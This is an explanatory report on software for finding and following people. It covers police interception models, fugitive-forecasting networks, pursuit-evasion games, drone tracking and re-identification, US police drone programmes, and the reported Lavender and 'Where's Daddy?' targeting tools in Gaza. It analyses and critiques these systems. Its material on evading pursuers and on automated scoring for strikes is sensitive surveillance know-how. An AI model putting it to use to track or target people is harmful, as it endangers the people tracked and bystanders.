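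Speed also depends on how the two steps fit together. The usual method reruns the simulation for every arrangement it tries. Van Droffelaar's program runs the simulation once and treats the routes as fixed. *Simulation–optimization configurations for real-time decision-making in fugitive interception* (van Droffelaar, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2024) found that this cut computing time tenfold on large problems. Because the routes are fixed, however, the simulated fugitive cannot react to the police.

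She compared the program with a real control room using three raids on German cash machines. Dutch gangs break into the machines with explosives or a ramming car, then drive home in fast stolen vehicles. Because the crime happens across the border, the Dutch police have time to take up positions. She chose cases more than three years old in which staff had recorded those positions well. For each case, the program simulated 1,000 drives to random points in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Utrecht. The simulated drivers followed the shortest path but took a wrong turn at 2 percent of junctions.

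| Raid | Police units | Simulated routes covered by the real positions | Covered by the calculated positions | Units needed for the calculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhineland-Palatinate | 9 | 57.3% | 87.7% | 8 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | 16 | 84.6% | 100% | 11 |
| North Rhine-Westphalia, near the border | 22 | about 94% | 100% | 7 |

Both scores in the table count simulated routes, and the optimiser chose its positions using those same routes, which the control room had never seen. The control room had information about the suspects and experience of earlier raids, but the simulation included neither. The calculated positions could therefore hardly have scored lower, and their higher score does not show that they would work better in a real pursuit. The simulation also included no routes to towns outside the three cities.

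There is a little evidence that the simulated routes are realistic. In two of the three cases, somebody spotted the suspects on one of these routes; in the third, nobody saw them. This is a weak test because a thousand routes spread along the main roads, and van Droffelaar claims only that the result is a first sign of plausibility. She also writes that she does not know whether the real and calculated positions differ because her simulated drivers are too simple or because the police plan was too narrow.

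The scores also assume that a unit catches every driver who passes it. In the second raid the police had put five units on a single road, and the scoring counted them as one. But a car can slip past in heavy traffic, and stopping it usually takes several vehicles to box it in. Van Droffelaar suggests a correction in which the first unit on a route catches 80 percent of its drivers and the second catches 80 percent of the rest, or another 16 percent. In the third raid, a single unit near Nijmegen covers 85.4 percent of the simulated routes. With the correction it would cover 68 percent. The table's result that seven units can do the work of 22 therefore doesn't show that the other fifteen are unnecessary.

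Despite these objections, the simulation was useful in a more modest way. In the third raid, it showed two border crossings that the police had left open. Staff could check a gap like that against what they know within seconds, and it would be useful even if they believed none of the percentages.

### Calm fugitives and frightened ones

The cash-machine test used a driver who takes the shortest path and occasionally makes a mistake. Other drivers are just as plausible. *The Effect of Models of Fugitive Behavior on Police Interception Strategies* (van Droffelaar, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2025) draws on criminology to model a "cool" fugitive, who has planned his escape, and a "hot" one, who is under stress. Both choose routes as if obstacles added time to the journey. The cool driver will go up to 30 seconds out of his way to avoid a camera and up to 10 seconds to avoid a traffic light. The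 hot driver ignores cameras, will go up to 20 seconds out of his way to avoid a traffic light, and prefers wide, fast roads. Interviews with experts provided the ranking and rough size of these penalties. A third fugitive turns at random at every junction, as many theoretical papers assume.

The researchers calculated police positions for each type of driver, then tested them against the other types. In Winterswijk, a small Dutch town near the German border, the positions worked about equally well for cool and hot drivers because only a few roads lead out. In Utrecht, where many roads are equally attractive, positions that suited one type performed poorly against another. Results in Manhattan fell in between, since most simulated drivers headed for the riverside roads, but hot drivers who took many wrong turns spread across the whole grid. The random driver hardly left the neighbourhood of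 the crime, and the researchers conclude that the police should not base real decisions on this type.

This shows how much the cash-machine scores depend on one untested choice. A gang that brings explosives and a stolen car has presumably planned its route home, so the cool model, which avoids cameras, might have suited those cases better than the shortest path. Nobody can check this, because data on the routes of real fugitives do not exist, according to van Droffelaar and colleagues. What the police know comes mostly from the people they caught, who may have driven differently from those who got away. Gangs also change their habits once the police learn them. The safest approach in the study was to plan for a mixture of all the cool and hot routes. This gave the police fairly reliable positions for every type of driver, though seldom much better ones than a plan made for the driver's actual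 type.

### Changing the plan during the chase

A plan made at the start becomes less useful as new sightings come in. Adjusting it can be difficult because a police car that has crossed a bridge needs time to get back. Van Droffelaar calls these situations lock-ins and used simulations to compare several ways of avoiding them.

Periodic re-optimisation regularly recalculates all positions, using only the routes still consistent with the latest evidence. It can use a caller's report from anywhere on the map, and could fairly easily be adapted to unreliable cameras. But it plans as if no new information will arrive, so it may send cars into a lock-in. Direct policy search works out rules in advance that tell each unit how to respond to what the number-plate cameras detect or fail to detect. These rules account for the value of future sightings and give an answer within milliseconds, though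 dispatchers may find it hard to understand why a car should turn left. A third method, which arranges the rules in a readable tree, took too long to find good ones.

All of the methods beat a fixed plan, especially when few units were available. She recommends policy search where lock-ins are likely and re-optimisation in most cities. The comparison assumed that cameras never err and that calculation takes no time, and accounting for camera errors or calculation delays could change the ranking.

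### GrAMMI: learning the fugitive's habits

A programmer who doesn't know how fugitives behave can try training a neural network on examples. In 2023 Ye's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a network called GrAMMI. Its inputs are the time and place of every sighting so far and the recent positions of the pursuers, labelled by type (camera, search party or helicopter). Its output is a probability map of where the fugitive is now, or will be in 30 or 60 minutes.

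The map is a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of bell-shaped hills:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁*N*₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂*N*₂(*x*, *y*) + …

Each *N* is a hill centred on a place where the fugitive might be, and it is wider when the estimate is less certain. The weights *w* add up to 1. If he could be heading for either of two hideouts, the network can put a hill on the way to each, whereas a single hill would have to sit between them, which may be somewhere he certainly is not. During training, an extra term rewards the network for keeping the hills distinct.

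The main test was a simulated prison escape. For up to 72 hours, the fugitive crosses a map of 2,428 by 2,428 cells towards a hideout, keeping to the forest where he can. The pursuers can follow but never catch him, so that the researchers could study long forecasts. The researchers varied how far the pursuers could see to produce three detection rates.

GrAMMI's published errors are small decimals with no stated unit. *Adversarial Search and Tracking with Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sparsely Observable Environment* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper by the same group, gives the same map a width of 51 km and expresses positions on a scale from 0 to 1. If GrAMMI's errors use that scale too, as seems likely, multiplying them by 51 converts them to kilometres.

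| Detection rate | Average error now | 30 minutes ahead | 60 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 0.061 (3.1 km) | 0.081 (4.1 km) | 0.107 (5.5 km) |
| 44.0% | 0.049 (2.5 km) | 0.073 (3.7 km) | 0.113 (5.8 km) |
| 63.1% | 0.015 (0.8 km) | 0.046 (2.3 km) | 0.092 (4.7 km) |

In the hardest version, the error grows by about three quarters in an hour, from 3.1 km to 5.5 km. A circle with the smaller radius covers about 30 square kilometres and one with the larger about 94, so a helicopter crew working from the later forecast would have three times as much ground to search. Frequent sightings cut the present error by three quarters but the error an hour ahead by only 14 percent, because knowing exactly where a man is does not reveal where he has decided to go.

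GrAMMI did better than a standard network given only the sightings. In the hardest version, the standard network's error an hour ahead was 0.136. Giving GrAMMI the pursuers' positions made little difference in that version (0.107 with them, 0.110 without), even though they show where the team has looked and found nothing. Ye and colleagues explain that an empty patch of forest rules out very little on so large a map. The silent camera was informative because there were only three roads.

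The test was easier than a real escape would be. Every sighting was accurate, and the network trained on about 300 complete escapes, with the fugitive's true position at every step. No police force has such a record. The fugitive also followed a script: he headed for a hideout, ran for the nearest dense forest when he noticed a pursuer, and made for another hideout if that failed. A network trained this way may learn the script but little about evasion in general.

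*Diffusion-Reinforcement Learning Hierarchical Motion Planning in Adversarial Multi-agent Games* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, trained the fugitive to avoid detection in an adjusted version of the same escape. The pursuers detected this fugitive at a rate of 0.07, compared with 0.34 for a scripted one, and both fugitives reached a hideout 98 percent of the time. This is a concern for GrAMMI, which forecasts from sightings and would have had far fewer to use, though the study did not test it against the trained fugitive.

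### Pursuit as a game

Game theorists model the chase as a pursuit-evasion game, in which one or more pursuers try to catch an evader. They assume that each side chooses its moves with the other's in mind. On a street map, the players usually take turns, each moving to an adjacent junction or staying put.

If everyone can see everyone, a computer can solve a small game by working backwards. It marks every position in which the pursuers have already won, then every position from which they can force a win in one move, then in two, and so on. This gives a table *D* of the number of moves to capture. The pursuers then choose the move whose worst outcome is least bad:

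best move = the *p* that minimises the largest *D*(*p*, *e*) over all the evader's replies *e*

This is a worst-case strategy. If capture is possible, it guarantees capture within a certain number of moves, however well the evader plays.

Under partial observation, the pursuers see only part of the map and can no longer choose their moves from the table alone. In *R2PS* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), they keep a list of the junctions where the evader could be. If they last saw him at a crossroads, one move later he could be at any of five junctions: the crossroads itself or one of its four neighbours. If two of those are in view and empty, three remain, and after the next move the list grows again. The pursuers also assign a probability to each junction, by default treating all his possible moves as equally likely. This is Bayesian search again, but with a perfect camera, so the probability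 for any junction they see to be empty drops to zero.

Pursuers who averaged over the probabilities caught the evader more often on all ten maps than those who prepared for the worst junction on the list. The more cautious pursuers lost games because they tended to hang back when the list was long. They caught the evader in 24 to 73 percent of games, depending on the map, compared with 36 to 94 percent for pursuers who averaged.

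Lu's group, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, then trained a neural network to play the pursuers on maps it had never seen. Recalculating the table for a map of 1,000 junctions takes over two minutes, which is too long if a traffic jam has just closed a street. The network takes less than a second. The two pursuers could see two junctions ahead and won if one of them got next to the evader within 128 moves. Their success rates varied widely between maps, as four of the maps show.

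| Map | Evader who stays put | "Optimal" evader | Evader trained to beat these pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-by-ten grid | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Times Square | 100% | 95% | 27% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 100% | 38% | 10% |
| Sagrada Familia | 99% | 20% | 20% |

The "optimal" evader is optimal only against pursuers who see everything. These pursuers have blind spots, and an evader trained against them learned to exploit those blind spots, especially around Times Square. Both evaders see the whole map and know the pursuers' next move before choosing their own, which a real fugitive could not do. An evader that didn't know the pursuers' next move in advance lost at least 90 percent of games on every map.

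Pursuers succeed more often when they know the evader's habits. When Lu and colleagues gave them the specially trained evader's actual habits, instead of having them assume that all moves were equally likely, their success rate on a map of the Bund in Shanghai rose from 23 to 54 percent. On the grid, their success rate fell from 100 to 42 percent when they worked from stale information, revising their probabilities only at every third move.

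Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, found an even steeper drop when the opponent changed. In their simulations, described in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, two drones hunt a third among buildings and trees. One flies high to see a wide area, and the other flies low to see under the foliage and make the interception. The pursuers won 80 percent of games against the kind of evader they had trained on, but 3 percent against an evader that had trained to beat them. They still caught sight of that evader in 68 percent of games.

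The remedy was to give the drones a second set of tactics and a classifier, a program that uses what they have seen to guess which kind of evader they face. This raised the 3 percent win rate to 28 percent. But drones that began with the right tactics sometimes switched to the wrong ones, and in one pairing their win rate fell from 60 to 45 percent. The classifier had been right 98 percent of the time in training, but it had learned from games in which the drones never changed tactics halfway through.

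*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) again pairs a high-flying drone with a low-flying one. It focuses on how to choose between tactics, a choice that also affects what the drones can see later. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) examines the value of good sensors. In its calculations, a pursuer that can outmanoeuvre the evader may still do worse overall if its measurements are noisy enough. Neither line of work yet deals fully with an evader who deliberately deceives the sensors.

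### Simulation and the field

In simulation, these methods work as intended. They use the absence of sightings to narrow down where the fugitive might be, place cars where likely routes converge, and catch evaders who resemble the ones in training. Across the studies, prediction fails on maps with many equivalent roads, after a long gap without a sighting, and when the program's assumptions about the fugitive's habits are wrong.

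There is much less evidence from outside computer simulations. Wu and Ye's group steered small robots around an indoor test floor with a search program that used a forecast of the fugitive's position. The robots kept track of the fugitive until he reached his hideout, while robots following hand-written rules went round the wrong side of an obstacle. The group had no drones available, so a projected red circle represented the helicopter. The Delft cases used real roads and real police positions, but the fugitives were imaginary and no officer took up a calculated position. The police endorsement on Flock's website adds little. The predictions in Tehran are weak evidence about fugitives because they relied on the bodyguards' regular routines, and a fugitive has just abandoned his own.

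Van Droffelaar proposes to close the gap in stages. Control-room staff would first compare their own plans with the program's on past and invented cases, and explain the differences. Police could then try the program on minor matters, such as drivers with unpaid fines, in a trial that randomly decides whether the control room gets its advice. She warns that every incident is different, which makes any effect hard to measure. Even if the program raised the share of such drivers intercepted from 30 to 40 percent, a standard calculation calls for about 350 pursuits with the advice and 350 without it to detect the difference reliably. All of these models lack data on the routes taken by people who got away. A trial of that size could begin to supply it, at least up to the last camera that recorded them.

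## How do drones follow a person once they are found?

Once a drone has a fugitive in view, the software has to keep him there for as long as the battery lasts. This is hardest when he walks under a tree or into a crowd, because the software must then identify him among the people who come out.

### The control loop

Suppose that Martin Cole, the wanted man in the invented example, leaves his sister's house by the back door as officers knock at the front. A drone is overhead, and its operator marks his figure on the screen. From then on the software repeats a loop several times a second:

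1. It detects people. A neural network draws a box around everyone in the video frame, here Cole and two neighbours.
2. It links each box to a track, by comparing the new boxes with the place where it expected each person to be and with how each person looked before.
3. It estimates motion. After allowing for the drone's own movement, it works out how fast Cole is going and in which direction, and predicts his next position.
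4. It steers, turning the camera or moving the drone so that the predicted position stays near the middle of the picture.
5. If no box fits Cole's track, it searches again. It flies towards the place where he should be by now, perhaps climbing for a wider view, and compares everyone who appears with its stored images of him.

A common measure for the second step is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If Cole's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and it lies 20 pixels to the side of the expected box, the shared area is 2,000 pixels, the total is 6,000 and the score is one third. A neighbour who crosses exactly where the software expected Cole would score higher than Cole, so most trackers also compare appearance.

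Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole loop in a simulator in *DeTrack*. Their drone's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, so a target 160 pixels right of centre is about 27 degrees to the right. The drone turns at most 45 degrees a second and gets a new command every half-second, so one command can turn it by at most 22.5 degrees, and the target is still off-centre when the next picture arrives. Steering errors also build up, because a badly aimed camera gives the software a worse picture to steer by.

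The simulated targets follow routes averaging 80 metres, about a minute's walk. The routes are set in a town, a city, a park and countryside, among other moving people and vehicles and sometimes in fog, snow or darkness. A run counts as a success if the drone ends within a set horizontal distance of the target.

| How the drone steers | Share of time target is visible | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
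| No steering by the tracker | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Simple rule that centres the target | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Standard trained controller | 25.9% | 14.1% |
| Best method, which also imagines the view from higher and lower | 29.0% | 17.7% |
| Controller that knows the target's true path | 96.3% | 95.7% |

The same tracking software finds the target in the picture in all five rows. It does well in the last row, so the main difficulty is keeping the camera in the right place. Height is part of the problem because a drone sees a wide area from high up, but the target may shrink to a few pixels. Lower down, the camera captures more detail, but more walls and branches are in the way.

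The 17.7 percent came from a simulated drone with a low-resolution camera fixed to point straight ahead and no pilot to help it. It is not a success rate for police drones, which have zoom lenses and usually a person at the controls. A newer simulated benchmark, *Towards 360° Embodied UAV Tracking Without Turning* (2026), gives the drone a camera that sees in every direction, so it never has to turn to keep the target in view, though a roof can still hide the target.

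### Recognising the same person again

If Cole walks behind a garage and three men come out, the software must determine which of them to follow. Recognising the same person after a gap, or from another camera, is called re-identification. A neural network turns each image of a person into a list of numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for images of the same person and different lists for different people. The software then ranks the three men by how closely their numbers match Cole's. From a drone's height a face is often too small to help, so the comparison depends mostly on clothes, build and sometimes gait.

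Crowds make this harder because each extra person is someone the drone could mistake for Cole. Suppose each bystander has a 2 percent chance of looking more like the stored images than Cole now does. The chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with five bystanders and 64 percent with 50. Each bystander's chance is higher if they are dressed like Cole, or if he is half hidden by a hedge and so looks less like his earlier pictures.

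Many trackers update their stored images of a person while following them, since people look different from each side. If a tracker switches to the wrong person, it starts storing that person's appearance, so every later frame seems to confirm the mistaken match and the track looks unbroken on the operator's screen.

*VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in re-identification from the air. The footage showed 371 people on seven university campuses in Portugal, Turkey, Angola and India. Each person walked for 20 seconds in front of a camera on the ground. A drone then filmed them outdoors from 18 positions, at heights of 5.8 to 120 metres, in two sessions for which they wore different clothes. Ten teams had to match the recordings.

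Given drone footage of a person, the best team's program ranked the right person first among the ground recordings in 37.8 percent of cases and in the top five in 65.3 percent. Matching footage from one drone to footage from another, as two drones would have to do to hand over a pursuit, was harder still, and the first choice was correct in 25.4 percent of cases.

The organisers' main score is mean average precision, which is higher when a program ranks all of a person's clips near the top. If the right clips come second and fifth, for example, the program gets the average of 1/2 and 2/5, or 45 percent. The best team scored 43.9 percent for drone-to-ground matching. Averaged over all teams, the score fell from 33.2 percent at low altitude to 17.7 percent at the greatest heights. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of the field, names viewing angle as the main obstacle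 to matching drones with ground cameras. Within the drone footage, however, angle mattered less than height, since looking straight down instead of obliquely lowered the score by only about three points.

The competition was harder than a short pursuit in one respect, because Cole will probably come out from behind the garage a few seconds later, close to where he went in and in the same clothes. The scores better indicate whether a drone could recognise him the next day, and they suggest it usually could not.

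### Drones as first responders

A growing number of American police departments run "drone as first responder" programmes, in which a drone waits at a fixed site, often a roof, and flies to emergency calls. The police in Chula Vista, California, started theirs in October 2018, according to the department's *Drone Program*. The Federal Aviation Administration had granted 976 waivers for these programmes by April 2025. It then simplified the procedure and issued more than 976 others by February 2026, according to *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*.

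Usually a staff member listens to calls and decides whether to send a drone, but some launches involve almost no human input. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a technology brief for police, describes drones that take off when a sensor detects gunfire, and software now owned by Flock that can select which emergency calls get a drone and launch the nearest one. Miami Beach has been testing a drone that flies to an officer's body camera when the officer asks for backup, though pilots there still fly most missions by hand.

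Flying to the scene is the easiest part to automate. In St. Cloud, Florida, software flies the drone to the address and steers around obstacles while the pilot watches the route and switches between the zoom and heat cameras, according to Reyes in *'No-brainer'*. Orlando flies the Skydio X10, an American-made drone that St. Petersburg, Florida, also uses. Orlando's drones can automatically follow a target vehicle, according to Police1's *'Keep our community safe'* (2026). This is close to a system acting on its own, but a person still chooses the car.

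St. Petersburg's police drone programme had 11 drones and 37 certified pilots in May 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported. By August it had 14 drones and 60 pilots, according to *'It Felt Like Cheating'* (2026), a Tampa Bay Times article. Three of the drones sit on the roof of police headquarters. Officers can launch them remotely and send them up to three miles. They fly at 200 to 400 feet (about 60 to 120 metres) for half an hour on one battery. The police delete the video after 30 days unless it contains evidence, and they do not use face recognition on it. Police drone systems also commonly log the flight path and details of the call.

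Schenectady, New York, and Brookhaven, Georgia, publish data on their drone flights. Schenectady's figures come from the National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), an article by the drone maker Brinc that quotes the city's public dashboard. Brookhaven's figures come from CJTTEC's brief, and Chula Vista's come from NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds*.

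| Department | Period | Flights or calls | Drone there first | Response time | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg | January to 21 July 2026 | 2,575 flights | – | About 2 minutes to nearby places | No total |
| Schenectady | 2025 to June 2026 | 1,529 flights | 57% | – | 84 "supported" |
| Brookhaven | 2024 | Over 1,700 calls | 72% | 70 seconds on average | – |
| Orlando | October 2025 to June 2026 | Over 900 deployments | 43% | – | Over 150 suspects located |
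| Chula Vista | Since 2018 | Over 20,000 calls | – | 3.5 minutes on the most urgent calls | 3,038 "assisted" |

Schenectady's drones supported about one arrest for every 18 flights. Chula Vista's assisted in roughly one arrest for every seven calls, but "assisted" could mean anything from following a man over fences to filming officers who already had him. Most flights are short. Schenectady's last 14 minutes on average, and the totals in West Palm Beach Police Department's *Aerial Drone as First Responder (DFR)* work out at about 12 minutes and 1.6 miles per flight. Skydio (2025), which sells software for swapping drones in the air, found that about one call in six needed more time on the scene than one drone's battery allowed.

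A drone is also much better at following someone than at finding them. In July a St. Petersburg detective looking for a missing 11-year-old flew a drone in a tight grid over gardens, trees and a lake for almost an hour. He found nothing, but a petrol-station clerk rang the police to say that a boy had come in alone to buy a drink.

### Fewer car chases, or more people followed?

A car chase endangers the driver, the officers and anyone else on the road. With a drone overhead, patrol cars can drop back and officers can arrest the driver after the car stops. Drones can also follow suspects on foot. Sergeant Robert Long, who supervises St. Petersburg's drones, told the Tampa Bay Times about those suspects that "you're not going to outrun a drone".

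A driver can outrun a police drone. St. Petersburg's drones reach 46 mph, according to FOX 13 News' *Drones with live camera feed give St. Petersburg police officers real-time information*. A car doing 70 mph gains 0.4 miles on such a drone every minute, and if it starts beside the police station, it leaves the drone's three-mile range in under three minutes. A zoom lens partly compensates for the distance if no building blocks the view. The drone does best in dense streets, where it can fly straight while the car has to turn and wait. The safety argument for drones also depends on the driver slowing down once the sirens stop. If he keeps speeding, he still endangers other road users, though the police cars no longer do.

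Not every drone pursuit replaces a car chase. If a department already forbids its officers to chase people over minor offences, a drone lets them follow drivers they would otherwise have let go. That may be good policing, but it doesn't reduce the number of car chases.

Such extra pursuits are likely because drones are cheap to send. Brookhaven's police estimate that sending one costs about a tenth as much as sending an officer and a car. Police1 describes how the department diverted a drone already in the air for another call to a car wash where someone had reported drug dealing. The drone filmed two sales, and officers watching the video stopped the people involved. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Philadelphia has deployed its 21 drones nearly 8,000 times, for traffic jams as well as fugitive arrests and shootings. St. Petersburg has flown drones over a Pride parade and political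 protests.

Police answer that they do not patrol with drones, and Tampa, St. Petersburg and Chula Vista all have policies against it. These policies require an incident before officers launch a drone, but they do not limit how minor the incident can be, so the car-wash flight would comply. Following someone used to take staff and hours. This "organic friction," as Rachel Levinson-Waldman described it, limited police most in minor cases.

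There appears to be no published study of either effect. Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer at the University of South Carolina, is evaluating the programme in Montgomery County, Maryland. His early results cover arrival times and calls that drones resolved without a patrol. In San Francisco, AEA RCT Registry's *Trial Phoenix* (2026) registers a study of lower-priority calls, but car chases don't usually begin with such calls. Skydio links San Francisco's drones and intelligence centre to a 30 percent fall in crime, but there is no comparison group to show that either caused it. The City of Berkeley's *CLJC DFR PAB Presentation* compares how many crimes police solve with many or few drones, and notes that this comparison cannot establish a cause.

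Researchers would need to count chases, crashes and injuries in similar cities with and without drones to test the safety claim. To test the worry about routine following, they would need to know how often drones followed people, for how long and for what offences. Flight logs already contain routes and times, so a department that also recorded its reason for following each person could supply much of this information from its own files.

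### When the drone carries a weapon

CNA's *Drones as First Responders* (2025) describes how police drones developed from military ones. Both can use the same control loop, but a police drone's track guides officers to a person, while in a military strike it guides a weapon. The attack on Hajizadeh, for example, changed course as he walked to another building. A military drone may also have to keep following its target while an enemy jams its radio link.

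Police drones in the programmes described here carry cameras, loudspeakers and lights. Tampa Police Department says its own policy and a Florida statute forbid arming them, and Brookhaven, Chula Vista and Montgomery County have similar policies. The barriers to arming police drones are legal more than technical. Kaushal Kafle, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of South Florida, asked in the Tampa Bay Times whether police would one day want drones that shoot at suspects.

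If the software has switched to the wrong man behind the garage, police officers can still discover the mistake when they reach him. With an armed drone, someone has to notice the switch on the screen before the strike, even though the track still looks unbroken.

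## How have armed forces used AI to hunt individuals?

The fullest public account of an army using software to pick out, find and kill people concerns the Israeli army in Gaza in late 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, rests almost entirely on anonymous testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the software during the war. The army disputes much of what they said.

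Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and abducted 240. Until then, according to the officers, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. For each target, intelligence staff had to gather evidence of his rank, find out where he lived and learn when he was there. After the attack, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

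### From a score to a strike

A program called Lavender gave nearly every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. It learned which traits known members shared, then looked for those traits in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" and gives examples of such traits, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. But *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people displaced by war also change phones and addresses.

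Officers choose the threshold score above which a person is marked. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and that the number changed with the threshold. When targets ran short, the army attacked people with lower scores. At times it defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the list included police officers and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to act on the list without looking at the evidence behind each name. The widely quoted 10 percent error rate comes from this check. It covers only affiliation, at whatever threshold applied at the time, and would probably rise if the threshold were lowered, because that adds people with weaker evidence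 against them. One source also said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters. If the staff who checked the sample counted such people as Hamas members, they would have undercounted the errors.

B. spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, checking only that the person was a man, which he could tell from a voice. The army reasoned that the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The check would catch a phone that a militant had handed to his wife, but not one he had handed to his son or brother. B. said that such handovers caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

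A second program, "Where's Daddy?", followed marked people and alerted an officer when one seemed to have entered his family's home. The officers said the army preferred to strike there because its surveillance could easily link everyone in Gaza to a house. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Other software estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. It took the number of people who lived in the house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to have left. A house with ten residents counted as five people if half the neighbourhood had left. If families leave together, each such house holds either ten people or nobody, so the estimate may be right on average but wrong for every house. B. said the limit was five civilian deaths for a while, in which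 case the estimate would have allowed a strike on a house with all ten residents at home. The sources said the army no longer watched houses to check the estimate.

The location given in the alert could be hours old when the bomb fell. In one case an officer's team understood that the target was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. He had moved elsewhere with his family in the meantime, and two other families with children were in the building.

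The sources said that after strikes on junior targets, the army dropped its usual check on whom it had killed. They did not know how many civilians had died or whether the target was among the dead.

The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One, called E., said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved the sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, and another source said tens of thousands of names entered the tracking systems some weeks after that. The six officers had different jobs and could easily be remembering different phases of the war. The discrepancy matters because nobody outside the army can tell how many of the 37,000 it attacked.

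### The army's account

In a statement published by The Guardian and reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the Israeli army denies using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The army describes Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources.

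| Claim | Officers who made it | The army's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked some 37,000 people | Four | The database is not a list of people approved for attack |
| Reviewing a junior target took about 20 seconds | One | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior target | Two | It assesses each strike individually |
| The army used only unguided bombs against junior targets | Three | The "clear majority" of its munitions are precision-guided |
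| The army bombed a home after the target had left | Three | The statement does not address this |

Some of these answers are compatible with the testimony. A directive can require an independent examination that officers under pressure carry out in 20 seconds. CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45 percent of Israel's air-dropped munitions in Gaza were unguided. A small majority would therefore have been guided, but the estimate does not show which bombs fell on junior targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

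The army's denial about prediction is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set the threshold, and people made the final decisions. He also said the software had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in May 2021. The army may mean that this software only advises, or that it is separate from Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection.

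### Human Rights Watch's technical assessment

In September 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four of the army's digital tools using public statements, press reports, interviews and data that the army had apparently put online by mistake. It had no access to Lavender, but concluded from the lecture that the software described there was either Lavender or built on the same technology, and that this software used positive-unlabelled learning.

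This method suits a case in which the army knows some members of a group but cannot say of anyone else that he is certainly not one. The program learns to tell people on the known list from everyone else. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto gave a standard way to turn its output into a probability in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008):

probability of membership = probability of being on the known list ÷ *c*

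Here *c* is the share of all members whom the army already knows. If the army knows a quarter of them (*c* = 0.25) and 5 percent of people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts are on the list, the formula gives everyone with that pattern a 20 percent probability of membership.

The formula works only if the known members are a random sample of all members. If the pattern is typical of commanders and the army already knows every commander, then only 5 percent of people with the pattern are members and the rest are innocent. The formula would still imply that there were three unknown members for every known one. B. said that Israel had not known who the junior operatives were, so the people it did know were probably not a random sample. It is not publicly known whether Lavender's developers used this formula or corrected for the problem.

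Human Rights Watch calls the process largely guesswork when most of the data are unconfirmed, and considers it unfit for deciding whom an army may attack. It also doubts the accuracy of the phone locations. Estimating a phone's position from nearby masts is imprecise even in good conditions, and in Gaza bombing had wrecked the network and power cuts had left many phones uncharged. An exact position would still not show who was carrying the phone.

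Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with the function of "Where's Daddy?" but no other technical details. The data found online divided Gaza into 620 blocks and contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. The data resembled journalists' descriptions of the system that monitored evacuation, but Human Rights Watch could not establish its exact origin or use. It also could not document when or where the army had used any of the four tools. It does not classify them as autonomous weapons, because a person decides on each attack and carries it out separately.

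### Later evidence on Gaza

A New York Times investigation of December 2024, which drew on more than 100 soldiers and officials, is the best support for the officers' account of the rules. Diario TI's *Qué se sabe de la tecnología que Israel usa para elegir objetivos* summarises it at second hand. The limit on civilian deaths in planned strikes rose from zero to 20 on 7 October 2023 and fell to 10 on 5 November. By late January 2024, almost all such strikes needed special approval. These findings match what Abraham's two sources said about the early limit and its later tightening, but they do not confirm how the army used Lavender.

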